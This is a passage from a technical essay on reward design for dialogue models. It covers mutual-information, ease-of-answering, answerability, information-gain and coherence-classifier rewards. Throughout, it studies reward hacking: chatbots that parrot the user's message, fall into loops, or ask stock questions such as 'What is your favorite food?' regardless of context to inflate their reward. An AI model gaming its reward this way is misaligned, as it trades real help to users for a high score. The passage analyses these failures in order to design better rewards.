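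The mutual information term had a weight of only 0.1. The main objective was adversarial. A second network learned to tell human replies from generated ones, and the chatbot learned to produce replies that the second network couldn't tell from human ones. Zhang and colleagues also kept a small amount of ordinary imitation training for stability.

When the mutual information term was added to the adversarial system, BLEU rose from 1.83 to 2.04 on Reddit conversations and from 0.62 to 0.85 on Twitter. Distinct-2 changed little, rising from 0.199 to 0.205 on Reddit and falling from 0.102 to 0.092 on Twitter. The term seems to have made replies fit their contexts better, while most of the extra variety came from the adversarial training.

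Training the forward and backward models together produced the most varied replies. Their distinct-2 score on Reddit was 0.220, still far below the 0.616 of human replies. Seven judges compared each pair of replies to 600 messages. They preferred this version's replies to those from Li and colleagues' reranking by 51.6% to 48.4% for informativeness, with no real difference in relevance. They preferred human replies to this version's by 61.5% to 38.5%. The improvement over reranking is small for a system that took about 3.5 times as much computing time to train as an ordinary chatbot.

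### What a copy scores

For the question about hiring a car in Lisbon, a backward model might give these illustrative log-probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the user's message. The mean across the five replies is −2.5.

| Reply | Backward log-probability per token | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| A, useful | −2.1 | +0.4 |
| B, parroting | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| C, word list | −1.0 | +1.5 |
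| D, generic | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| E, off topic | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The backward model can infer almost nothing about the context from D, and E suggests a conversation about baking. A scores fairly well because trams, a coast and a car suggest a visitor asking about car hire. But A gives no hint that the user has a sister or is travelling in May. To score higher, it would have to mention these facts, which the user already knows. B reveals nearly everything except the question about the car, so training encourages it almost six times as strongly as A.

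The original form of the score, which subtracts log p(y), is no better at detecting copies. If a chatbot repeats the user's message once in every 1,000 turns, a message about a sister in Lisbon has a one in 1,000 chance of being repeated. The chance of the same sentence appearing in a random conversation might be one in a trillion, which makes it a billion times more likely in its own context. The specific answer in the earlier example was 10,000 times more likely. The subtraction lowers the score of replies that are common in all contexts, so it does little against a copy of an unusual message, which is rare in other conversations.

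Adjusting λ may not help either. The Lisbon message has about 20 tokens, so B's total backward log-probability is 38 higher than A's, and A's is 38 higher than D's. Suppose the original model is 100 times more likely to produce A than B, as in the earlier calculation with similarity, and 1,000 times more likely to produce D than A. Then A beats D only when λ is above about 0.15, but B beats A once λ exceeds about 0.11, so no value of λ puts A first. If the original model were 100,000 times more likely to produce A than B, any λ between 0.15 and 0.23 would work. The method therefore depends on the original model very rarely copying.

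A KL penalty leads to the same trade-off. If the reward is the total backward log-probability, the policy that maximises the penalised objective ranks replies by this weighted sum, with β = (1−λ)/λ.

### The DialoGPT result

The clearest case of this exploit comes from DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019, *DIALOGPT*) built it by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 147 million Reddit conversations. They tried using the backward model first to rerank replies and then as a reward.

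For reranking, the chatbot sampled 16 replies, and a backward model of the same size picked the one that made the user's message most probable. The reply's own probability was not used. Distinct-2 rose from 26.3% to 45.6%, and BLEU fell slightly. The average reply grew from 12.2 to 17.2 words, compared with 13.1 for human replies. Reranking may explain some of that growth, since a longer reply has more room for clues about the message. Random sampling probably contributed too, because the baseline always chose the most probable next word. In the human evaluation, judges seemed to like the reranked replies at least as much as human ones. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to human replies on Reddit that were erratic or relied on memes the judges didn't know.

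They then trained the chatbot by policy gradient, with p(c|y) as the reward. The reward on held-out conversations rose steadily, but the chatbot learned to repeat the user's sentence. Zhang and colleagues called the result a "parroting model" and a "degenerate locally-optimal solution". They hypothesized that Transformers get trapped in such solutions because they represent text so well, and they left training with extra constraints to future work.

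"Locally optimal" implies that a better solution existed and that training failed to reach it, which seems inconsistent with the reward. A probability can't exceed 1, and a backward model given a copy of the message can predict the message almost perfectly, so a copy already scores close to the maximum. The backward model had learned from real conversations, in which people seldom repeat each other, so it may have given copies a probability slightly below 1. Other replies, such as a copy with a few words added, may score about as well, but none could score much higher. Zhang and colleagues write that mutual information "is maximized" in the parroting model, which fits a global optimum better than a local one.

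The distinction changes the remedy. If training had got stuck, more exploration or a better optimiser might have helped. If the copy earns the highest reward, a better optimiser will only find it sooner, so the designer has to change the reward or limit how far the policy can move.

The Transformer architecture may still explain why this chatbot learned to copy the message when earlier ones hadn't. A Transformer can look up each word of the message and reproduce it, which is harder for older networks that compress the whole message into one vector. But the 2018 system also differed in having adversarial and imitation terms, which both discourage replies that people wouldn't give.

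Reranking avoided the collapse because it can only choose among existing samples. With 16 samples, it can make any reply at most 16 times more likely. If the chatbot copies once in 10,000 replies, reranking can raise that to about once in 625. Policy gradient training has no such limit, because each update makes copies more common in the next set of samples.

### Copying without reinforcement learning

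Reranking can still encourage a lot of copying when the candidates contain partial copies. In *Learning from Perturbations*, Zhou, Li and Li (2021) give an example in which a user asks, "What have you done with him in the bar last night?" An ordinary chatbot answered "Nothing at all." The reply ranked highest by mutual information was "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night," which answers the question but mostly repeats the user's wording.

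One measure was how many words the replies shared with the last message. For another, 20 graduate students chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 5. The results below are for DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

| Method | Overlap with last message | Distinct-2 | Rated diversity | Rated consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 15.6 | 6.28 | 3.05 | 2.69 |
| Subtracting log p(y) | 26.7 | 11.27 | 3.10 | 2.78 |
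| Backward model | 31.5 | 9.29 | 3.02 | 2.82 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 15.4 | 9.81 | 3.34 | 3.05 |

The backward model doubled the overlap. The version that subtracts log p(y) has no backward model to exploit, but it also raised the overlap a lot, which suggests that the problem is mutual information itself. The distinct-2 scores show that automatic measures can mislead. Distinct-2 rose by almost half with the backward model, but the students saw no gain in diversity. Users' messages vary, so a chatbot that copies them appears varied too.

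Zhou and colleagues' remedy, inverse adversarial training, rewards a reply according to how much less likely it becomes when the program damages the conversation history:

$$R(y\mid c,c')=\log p(y\mid c)-\log p(y\mid c')$$

Here c′ is the damaged history. The program may shuffle or reverse the turns, drop some, keep only the most recent ones, or replace turns with others from the dataset. It also shuffles, drops or replaces words within turns. A generic reply is about equally likely given the original or damaged history, so it receives almost no reward. A second term penalises the chatbot for producing the same reply to the damaged history, unless the difference in likelihood exceeds a set margin. The context-swap test uses a similar comparison.

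How well this stops copying probably depends a great deal on the kind of damage. If c′ were a random conversation, the reward would roughly estimate PMI, and a copy would score very well. But several kinds of damage leave the last message intact. When the program keeps only the most recent turns, the chatbot can copy the last message as easily as before, so the likelihood hardly changes and the copy earns little reward. Changing words in the last message has the opposite effect and rewards copying.

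The training data may also have helped. Zhou and colleagues alternated between scoring the chatbot's own replies and scoring human ones, which seldom repeat the previous message. Removing the human replies lowered rated fluency from 2.86 to 2.68 and consistency from 3.02 to 2.91, while removing the chatbot's own replies changed the ratings by 0.05 or less. These results are decent evidence for the combined method, but weaker evidence that the reward would prevent parroting in pure reinforcement learning.

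### Mutual information in recent language models

Work on large language models has returned to both forms of the score, with more attention to exploits. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a backward model to train agents that answer questions by searching for information. A separate language model tries to reconstruct the user's question from the agent's searches. The reward is the embedding similarity between the real question and the reconstruction. Similarity favours copies here too, but the reconstruction is supposed to copy the question.

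An and colleagues expected "trivial lexical copying", in which the agent puts the question into a search query so that the reconstructing model can copy it. To prevent this, they hide the agent's final answer, which often restates the question, and replace the names in its queries with labels such as "location". They leave the search results visible because the agent doesn't write them. They also freeze the reconstructing model, which should stop the two models from developing a private code, and add a KL penalty.

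In An and colleagues' tests, masking the queries raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 0.545 to 0.606. The evidence for hiding the final answer is weaker. With unmasked queries, revealing the answer raised accuracy slightly, to 0.561, and they don't report a version that masks the queries but reveals the answer. The full system slightly outperformed a comparable agent trained on the correct answers, which scored 0.601.

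In conversation, the designer can't hide the reply because the reward has to judge it. A closer equivalent would be to hide the words the reply shares with the context before the backward model reads it. Reply B would then be mostly blanks, while A would lose little more than "car". Hiding shared words would still miss a close paraphrase that uses different ones.

*Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) returns to the first form of the score and uses no backward model. For each prompt, the base model writes one reply to that prompt and one to a random, unrelated prompt. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, then trains the model to prefer the first. Nam and colleagues show that this amounts to maximising the PMI between prompt and reply, computed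 with the frozen base model, minus a KL penalty.

None of this targets copying specifically, and a copy of the prompt would still have a very high PMI. The protection is indirect because the preferred replies are ordinary ones from the base model, and training never samples a new reply and rewards it, so a policy that starts copying gets no extra reward. Nam and colleagues suspected that measuring mutual information under the changing policy would encourage reward hacking. A reinforcement learning version that did this performed worse than their method in most settings. For one small model, a language model judge rated 39.7% of replies at least as good as a reference with reinforcement learning, compared with 78.8% with their method. But the two versions also use different training algorithms, so reward hacking may not explain the gap. And for the largest of the five models compared, with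 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on mutual information plus a judge's score beat their method on all three datasets.

The method raised average accuracy on maths and multiple-choice questions from 37.7% to 45.3% for the smallest Llama model and from 91.7% to 92.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model. A model that only repeated its prompts would have failed these tests, so the method seems unlikely to have caused that. But the tests wouldn't detect a milder habit, such as restating the question before answering it.

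Nam and colleagues also tested a version for personalisation, in which the context includes a fact about the user, u, such as having a maths PhD:

$$r(c,u,y)=\log p(y\mid c,u)-\log p(y\mid c)$$

The question c appears in both terms, so copying it earns no reward unless knowing u makes the copy more likely. Repeating the fact about the user can still earn a large reward. The opening "As someone with a maths PhD, you'll know that..." is much more likely when the model has seen that the user has one, whether or not the explanation that follows suits a mathematician. Language model judges preferred a 70-billion-parameter model's personalised replies to the same model's replies with prompting alone 54–62% of the time, but such judges may well treat a mention of the user's background as personalisation. The replies also became more varied, but as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, this doesn't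 rule out copying.

Other recent systems use mutual information for different purposes. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) uses it to make a model follow written principles, and *UpSkill* (2026) rewards a model for responding differently to the same prompt when a separate "skill" variable changes. The prompt also appears in both terms of the UpSkill reward. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the PMI between prompt and reply only to adjust training settings, so training rewards the model less directly for inflating it.

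Another possible guard is to use an estimate of mutual information that has a maximum. Santra, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning for Conversational Data using Discourse Mutual Information Maximization*, train a network to match contexts with their replies among the N pairs in a batch. Their estimate can't exceed log N, or about 6.2 for a batch of 480. They used it to learn representations of dialogue, but it could also serve as a reward. Reply A is specific enough to pick out the Lisbon question from 480 random messages, so it would score close to the maximum, and B could gain almost nothing by repeating the rest. D would still score badly, but B and C would roughly tie with A, so another part of the reward would have to distinguish between them.

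## Rewarding replies that are easy to answer

Similarity and mutual information compare a reply with what came before it, but a designer can also score a reply by what is likely to come next. Li and colleagues' 2016 chatbot earned part of its reward for replies that were easy to answer. Human judges found the trained chatbot's replies easier to answer, but the simplest way to earn such a reward is to ask a stock question that almost anybody can answer in any conversation. Recent systems instead reward a question for the information it elicits, or for how well the rest of the conversation goes.

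### Three terms

Li and colleagues scored each reply *y* with a weighted sum:

$$R=0.25\,r_{\text{ease}}+0.25\,r_{\text{new}}+0.5\,r_{\text{coh}}$$

For the ease term, they wrote a list S of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and measured how unlikely each one was as an answer to the reply:

$$r_{\text{ease}}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s\mid y)$$

N_s is the number of tokens in the dull response s. The probabilities come from a model trained only to imitate text, and this model stays fixed while the policy changes. Eight phrases can't cover every dull response, but Li and colleagues expected the model to represent the others similarly, so that a reply that made the eight unlikely would make the others unlikely too.

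The novelty term penalises a bot for repeating itself:

$$r_{\text{new}}=-\log\cos(h_{y'},h_y)$$

The vectors h represent the reply and the bot's previous turn, y′. Here, embedding similarity lowers the reward, and the reply is compared with the bot's words instead of the user's.

The coherence term is a form of mutual information that uses a backward model, p_back:

$$r_{\text{coh}}=\frac{1}{N_y}\log p(y\mid c)+\frac{1}{N_x}\log p_{\text{back}}(x\mid y)$$

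Here *x* is the other speaker's latest message.

The ease term doesn't include the context. The illustrative scores below are for replies to the question about hiring a car in Lisbon, including two new candidates that are questions.

| Reply | Ease score |
|---|---|
| A, useful | 3.1 |
| B, parroting | 2.9 |
| C, word list | 1.7 |
| D, generic | 2.2 |
| E, off topic | 3.2 |
| "Will you be leaving the city much?" | 3.9 |
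| "What's your favourite food?" | 4.2 |

C scores badly because a puzzled reader might respond "I don't know what you are talking about", and D leaves the user with little to say. Copying gets no extra reward, which is an improvement on similarity and mutual information. But the remark about baking bread scores as high as the useful answer, and the question about food scores highest. That question would get the same 4.2 in a conversation about tax or bereavement, so a context-swap test, which scores the same reply against unrelated contexts, would find no change. Of the three terms, only coherence measures whether the reply relates to what the other person said.

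### Two bots talking to each other

Li and colleagues first trained a network to imitate about 80 million exchanges from film subtitles. They then trained it by policy gradient with mutual information as the only reward, because a network that mostly produced "I don't know" would have left little variety for the next stage of training.

In that next stage, two virtual agents talked to each other. The first agent received a line from the subtitles, and the two then took turns, with five candidate replies at each step. Training maximized the total reward over the conversation, so the reward for a reply could include what it led to later. Conversations started at two turns and were limited to five because the number of possible branches grew exponentially with length.

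Li and colleagues also chose opening lines that were easy to answer. From a pool of 10 million, they kept the 0.8 million least likely to draw the response "I don't know what you are talking about". They gave "why?" as an example of a bad opening, because it is unclear how the conversation could proceed from there.

### Longer conversations and better ones

On 1,000 test messages, the simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for the mutual information model and 2.68 for the model trained only by imitation. The replies were also more varied, with a distinct-2 score of 0.041, compared with 0.031 for the mutual information model.

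The result for length is weaker than it looks, because longer conversations mainly show that the policy learned what it was rewarded for. A conversation ended when a bot produced one of eight dull phrases, or when two successive turns by the same bot shared more than 80% of their words. The ease term penalised replies likely to draw dull responses, and the novelty term penalised successive turns that resembled each other.

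The human judgments are better evidence because the judges weren't counting dull phrases. Three judges compared each pair of outputs, which included single replies to 500 messages and 200 simulated conversations of five turns each.

| Comparison | Full reward better | Mutual information better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
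| Quality of a whole conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The training clearly made replies easier to answer while hardly changing their quality as single replies. The large gain for whole conversations suggests that judging one reply at a time misses something. But the judges read conversations between two trained bots and never talked to one themselves. A bot that has learned to ask questions is well matched with another bot that readily answers them. Li and colleagues also didn't test removing individual terms from the reward, so we can't tell which term produced the gain, or whether most of it came from the simulation.

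### Loops, questions and drift

Some of the simulated conversations fell into loops. In the published example, one bot says its name is Daniel, the other asks "How old are you?", and the first replies "Twelve. What's your name?" The second bot says that its name is Daniel, and the same three lines repeat indefinitely, with the bots swapping roles each time.

Li and colleagues attribute the loop to the short history. A policy that reads only two turns cannot tell that it asked the same question six turns ago. That is surely part of the explanation, but the reward probably contributed too, because all three terms seem to favour this loop. "How old are you?" has an obvious answer, so it scores well on the ease term. The novelty term compares each turn only with the same bot's previous one, and in this loop those two always differ. The question about age is also easy to guess from the reply "Twelve",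 which raises the coherence score. A longer history would help the policy detect the loop, but this reward would do little to train it to leave.

The evaluation was also poor at detecting the loop. Successive turns by the same bot share few words, so the loop wouldn't trigger the rule for ending a conversation. It could run to the turn limit and raise the average length. Judges who saw only five turns would barely have seen it begin to repeat.

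The novelty term does prevent a simpler kind of loop. In one conversation, two copies of the mutual information model repeatedly say "See you later" to each other. If each bot copies the other, each also repeats its own previous turn, so the novelty term falls to zero. This protection depends on the partner copying back, so a bot that parroted a human user would avoid the penalty as long as the user kept saying new things.

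The trained model also tended to end its turns with a question. When asked its age, it said, "I'm 16, why are you asking?" Li and colleagues present this as a way of handing the conversation to the user. The bot answers first in that example, but not in others. When asked for its full name, it said only "What's yours?", and it answered "I don't want to go home tonight" with "Why?", which Li and colleagues had rejected as an opening line. The ease term is the most likely cause, because "I have no idea" is usually a less probable response to a question than to a flat statement. In Jaques and colleagues' experiments, bots rewarded directly for asking questions developed a more extreme form of the same habit.

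Sometimes the model moved to a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which they say trades relevance against repetition. The novelty formula rewards dissimilar turns quite heavily. If the similarity between a bot's successive turns falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the novelty term rises from 0.69 to 2.30, which adds 0.40 to the total after weighting. The coherence term would have to fall by 0.80 to cancel this. As the similarity approaches zero, the novelty term grows without limit, so the largest rewards go to turns unrelated to the bot's previous one, which encourages the model to change the subject.

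Su, Jhan and colleagues (2021), in *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes*, rewarded a chatbot for the reply it drew from its partner. In one version, they rewarded it for replies containing words for food, and it usually ended up asking "What is your favorite food?", whatever the context. When 19 people answered its messages, they used an average of 0.68 food words, compared with 0.05 when they answered the original chatbot. But they rated its relevance at 1.53 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for the original.

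This happened even though the reward included a coherence term, the probability that a separate language model would give the same reply. Without that term, the chatbot gave nearly identical replies to everything, so the term helped, but not enough. The harm also depended on what the chatbot was rewarded for getting its partner to say. When Su and colleagues rewarded the same kind of chatbot for making its partner sound anxious, its relevance rating was 3.21, slightly above the original's. Making someone anxious may require responding to what they have said, whereas the same question will get almost anyone to mention food.

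### Questions with an answer in the text

Answerability has a stricter meaning in research on question generation, where a model reads a document and writes a question about it. The question counts as answerable if the document contains the answer. Developers can check this automatically by giving the question and the document to a question-answering model, and use the result as a reward.

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, tested whether such a reward improves the questions. They gave their model a passage with the desired answer marked. The reward was an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between a question-answering model's answer and the marked one. Training on it raised the score by 3.9 points, but one of the resulting questions was "who in anglicans ?" The marked answer was "john wesley and charles wesley", which was followed in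 the passage by the word "anglicans" in brackets. The policy had learned to point to the answer's location without asking a real question.

Adding a reward for fluent language prevented the worst of the gibberish. The F1 score still rose by 2.0 points, but people's ratings of the questions fell from 3.34 to 3.05 for fluency and from 3.12 to 2.75 for relevance, on a 5-point scale. Human-written questions scored 4.67 and 4.72.

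Across all the rated questions, the F1 score correlated with human ratings of relevance at 0.439. It identified very bad questions fairly well, but a high score didn't mean that a question was good. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggested using it to filter or rerank finished questions. This limits the harm from the score's errors for the same reason that reranking limited parroting in DialoGPT.

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, found the same problem in a reward that didn't use a marked answer. Their reward was the question-answering model's confidence that it had located an answer in the document. Training raised this confidence, yet the share of questions that people judged answerable fell from 67% to 46%. The share of "what year" questions rose from 11.2% to 45.0%.

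The question-answering model was trained on a dataset with many questions about dates, and it seems to have learned to associate "what year" with answerable questions. One question that earned a high reward was "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" The document was about a book published in 1922, so it offered a year as a possible answer. Like "What is your favorite food?", "what year" is a stock question, but it exploits a weakness in a model rather than people's readiness to answer. Training on a relevance classifier worked better, raising the share of answerable questions to 70%.

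Xie and colleagues expected the reward to improve as question-answering models did. Today's models are far better and would probably be less easily misled by a mention of a year. But they are also good at working out what a badly worded question means, so their ability to answer a question may be even weaker evidence that it was worth asking.

*Reinforced Dynamic Reasoning for Conversational Question Generation* (2019) applied the idea to dialogue. Its system generates the next question in a conversation about a passage, using CoQA, a dataset of such conversations. The system is rewarded according to how well a question-answering model answers its questions. This suits a quiz or a reading exercise, where the questioner only has to ask for answers that are in the passage.

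Checking that the answer is already in the context suits an assistant much less well, because it rewards needless questions and penalises useful ones. If a designer used the Lisbon conversation as the passage, "When are you visiting your sister?" would score very well, because the user has already said May. "Will you be leaving the city much?" would score badly because the conversation doesn't contain the answer, which is why the assistant needs to ask.

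### Rewarding what the answer brings

A question that clarifies a request is useful if its answer tells the assistant something it didn't know. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) defines a reward on that basis. If G is the user's true goal, Q the question and A the user's answer, the reward is:

$$r=\log p(G\mid c,Q,A)-\log p(G\mid c)$$

Suppose the user in the Lisbon example wants to spend a few days at the beach, and the model gives that goal a probability of 0.2. The model asks whether the user will be leaving the city much, and the answer raises the probability to 0.8. The question earns a reward of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Asking about favourite foods or which month the user is travelling earns roughly zero.

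By Bayes' rule, and on the assumption that asking a question doesn't itself change the user's goal, the reward also equals:

$$r=\log\frac{p(A\mid G,Q,c)}{p(A\mid Q,c)}$$

This is pointwise mutual information again, but between the user's answer and the user's goal. The model can't raise it by copying the context, because it scores the user's words, not the model's. The drawback is that developers have to know the true goal during training, so they use datasets with known answers or simulated users with hidden goals.

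*InfoPO* (2026) avoids part of that requirement by comparing the probabilities of the model's next action with and without the user's feedback. It combines the difference with a reward for completing the task. The difference doesn't show whether the feedback helped, so in principle irrelevant feedback could earn a reward by distracting the model. *InfoPO* reports that large differences occurred mostly at steps that mattered to the task.

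Under either measure, a useless question earns about zero, so the model isn't penalized for asking it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) therefore adds an explicit reward for asking at the right time. Its system, CIGAsk, answers questions about documents and can first ask the user, played by GPT-4o, for clarification. Part of the reward is based on how much the user's response raises the log-probability of the correct answer, as calculated by a frozen copy of the model. CIGAsk also gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query or failing to ask about an ambiguous one.

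In one example about a company's accounts, the user asks for an amount without giving the year, and the table lists two years. A model prompted to ask for clarification responds with a generic question, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. CIGAsk asks which period the user means and then answers correctly.

These are the results on a set of questions about financial tables:

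| Version | Asks when query is ambiguous | Asks when query is clear | F1 of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| No reward for timing | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| No information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

Both terms improved the answers, but most of CIGAsk's questions would be needless because only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. In 1,000 queries with that mix, it would ask a question on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and about 218 of the 840 clear ones. The information gain term is meant to reward only useful questions, but it seems to have made this worse, since the model asks on about 26% of clear queries with it and 16.7% without it. One possible reason is that the simulated user knows the full request, so its response may make the correct answer more probable even when the model could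 have worked it out alone.

Freezing the model that calculates the gain mattered a great deal. When the policy scored its own questions while training, F1 fell to 0.607 and the policy asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries. This supports Nam and colleagues' suspicion that measuring mutual information under a policy that is still training is risky. Removing the timing reward roughly doubled the share of clarification turns that failed, often because the model restated the query instead of asking anything, a mild kind of parroting.

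### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

The other approach is to simulate what happens after a reply and reward the reply for the outcome. Li and colleagues did this in 2016 with the same three scores at every turn. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give their simulated user a goal, such as producing a particular document, and measure whether the conversation achieves it. The reward for a reply is the average score of the conversations that follow from it:

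$$r(c,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{task success}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},1)+\text{judge's score}\big]$$

The token penalty discourages long exchanges, and a language model scores how engaging the conversation is. To save computing time, the simulation runs only a few turns ahead. A clarifying question earns no immediate reward for task success, but it can earn a large one later if it improves the next answer.

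An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way did 18.5% better than the best baseline on average across three tasks. That gain is relative and starts from a low base. On hard maths problems, for instance, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a more important test, 201 people each wrote a document with the help of one of the assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model, which suggests that most of its questions did not waste their time. The same model with only a prompt to ask questions was slower than CollabLLM, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over."

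CollabLLM still asked some needless questions. On a separate test of question answering, it asked for clarification on 52.84% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.26% for the original model. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.40% to 72.32%. One participant in the writing study also said it had asked for information they had already given. The engagement score may be part of the cause, since a judge can find a question engaging even if it is unnecessary.

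Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, combine information gain with later success. They took real queries to a commercial assistant and removed details from them, so they knew exactly what was missing. Seven existing models, including GPT-5.4, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the vaguest queries. The reward for a question in their method, DialogGRPO, is:

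$$r=\alpha\min(n,n_{\max})+Q$$

Here n is the number of missing details that the answer supplies, and Q is an estimate of how well the final answer will cover what the user wanted, minus a penalty for each turn. If the answer to a question supplies no missing details, its reward is the average Q for that point in the conversation, minus the penalty for one turn.

The penalty appears to work. The trained model asked questions on 88.4% of queries whose purpose was unclear and 91.2% of those that also lacked details, but on only 5.2% of complete queries. When prompted to ask questions, the same model did so on 42.8% of complete queries. Removing Q hurt the final answers most, lowering their coverage score on the vaguest queries from 0.67 to 0.60. Without the reward for missing details, the model recovered fewer details per question.

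That last result may point to a new exploit, in which a model packs several questions into one to recover more details per turn. The cap n_max limits this only partly. The simulated user answers every part that matches a missing detail, and never gets tired, changes the subject or refuses. A person who asked about hiring a car might not want to be asked about dates, budget, luggage, driving experience and the beach all at once. Zhang, Bao and colleagues say that their gains are probably an upper bound for this reason. The training also transferred only partly to AmbigQA, a set of short factual questions, where the trained model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1%.

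## Using topic and coherence classifiers as rewards

A designer can train a classifier on examples of replies that fit their conversations and replies that don't, then use its output as the reward instead of deriving relevance from vectors or probabilities. The classifier can learn to reject almost any fault, but only if its training examples contain that fault. Developers have usually made the bad examples by drawing replies at random from other conversations. This mostly teaches the classifier to spot vocabulary that doesn't match the conversation, so it accepts generic replies, whose vocabulary suits any conversation.

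A topic classifier labels the subject of a turn, or checks the turn against a list of allowed subjects. A coherence classifier reads the context and the reply together and estimates whether the reply is a plausible next turn. After a question about hiring a car in Lisbon, "Lisbon has a famous aquarium" would pass a topic check for travel but is a poor next turn. "Sorry, could you say that again?" has almost no subject, but people often say it.

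### How each classifier becomes a reward

To build a topic classifier, developers label turns with one of K subjects and train a network to output a probability p_k for each subject. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{topic}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}t_k\log p_k(y)$$

Here t_k is 1 for the correct subject and 0 for the others, or a fraction when annotators disagree. If T is the set of allowed subjects, the reward can be the total probability the network gives them:

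$$r_{\text{topic}}(y)=\sum_{k\in T}p_k(y)$$

If travel is the only allowed subject, replies A, B and C to the Lisbon question would all score close to 1. This reward would therefore discourage replies about baking but would hardly favour the useful answer over the copy or the word list.

A coherence classifier needs pairs of contexts and replies. The label z is 1 if the reply really came next and 0 if the developers mismatched the pair, and the loss is:

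$$L_{\text{coh}}=-z\log g(c,y)-(1-z)\log\big(1-g(c,y)\big)$$

Older classifiers encode the context and the reply separately and then compare the two vectors, a design called a dual encoder. Later ones often feed both texts into a single network such as BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Developers can then freeze the classifier and use its output g, which lies between 0 and 1, as the reward. These are illustrative scores for the Lisbon replies, whose average is 0.63:

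| Reply | Coherence score | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| A, useful | 0.94 | +0.31 |
| B, parroting | 0.71 | +0.08 |
| C, word list | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| D, generic | 0.88 | +0.25 |
| E, off topic | 0.06 | −0.57 |

Unlike the similarity, backward-model and ease scores, this score ranks A first. But D scores only 0.06 lower, and the original model probably produces D far more often. If it is 1,000 times more likely to produce D than A, and the KL penalty's weight β is 0.1, training on this score multiplies the odds of A over D by exp(0.06/0.1), or about 1.8, which leaves D about 550 times more likely.

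### What the mismatched examples teach

The best evidence on mismatched examples comes from *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DailyDialog++. This dataset extends DailyDialog with up to five good replies to each context, written by annotators. For each of 11,429 contexts, annotators also wrote five bad replies that borrow words from the conversation. In one conversation, a speaker doubts that anyone can do 30 push-ups a minute, and a bad reply begins "Push up the window". Researchers call these replies adversarial negatives, and they call replies drawn from other conversations random negatives.

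Sai and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on 727 million Reddit exchanges and then on their own data. Half the replies in each test set were good, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Bad replies used in final training | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with adversarial negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.29% | 66.75% |
| Adversarial | 86.24% | 82.04% |
| Both | 88.67% | 92.65% |

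The classifier trained only on random negatives in this final stage accepted more than half of the adversarial ones. Checking for shared vocabulary is enough to reject most random replies, so this training did little to push the classifier toward subtler cues. When Sai and colleagues added 1% of their adversarial negatives, covering about 100 contexts, the share of adversarial replies it rejected in this test rose from 45.6% to 70.85%.

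They also tested the classifier on damaged versions of good replies. It accepted 87.9% of the originals, 69.3% after they jumbled the word order, and 60.1% after they removed everything but the nouns. A nouns-only reply is very similar to reply C, so a policy trained on this score could probably get a fairly high reward by producing lists of words.

Each way of making mismatched examples deals with a different fault:

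| Mismatched example | What gives it away | Lisbon reply it should lower |
|---|---|---|
| Reply from another conversation | Unrelated vocabulary | E |
| Real reply with its words shuffled | Broken grammar | C |
| Later reply from the same conversation | Wrong moment | None directly |
| Bad reply that borrows words from the context | Meaning doesn't fit | C, perhaps B |

None of these lowers D's score. Adversarial negatives could even raise it relative to other responses, because they teach the classifier to count words borrowed from the context against a response, and D borrows none.

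The main obstacle in 2020 was that people had to write adversarial negatives by hand. Language models can now write them. *DRE* (2025), a method for evaluating dialogue, still uses DailyDialog++ but also uses two other datasets for which GPT-4 wrote both good replies and adversarial negatives. A classifier may also need new examples when the subject changes. Without further training, Sai and colleagues' classifier was 82.7% accurate on Twitter conversations but only 62.7% accurate on conversations about films, even though the bad replies in both tests were random.

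### Why generic replies pass

Some simple arithmetic shows how D could score 0.88. If the training data contain equal numbers of real and random replies, the best possible classifier outputs:

$$g(c,y)=\frac{p(y\mid c)}{p(y\mid c)+p(y)}$$

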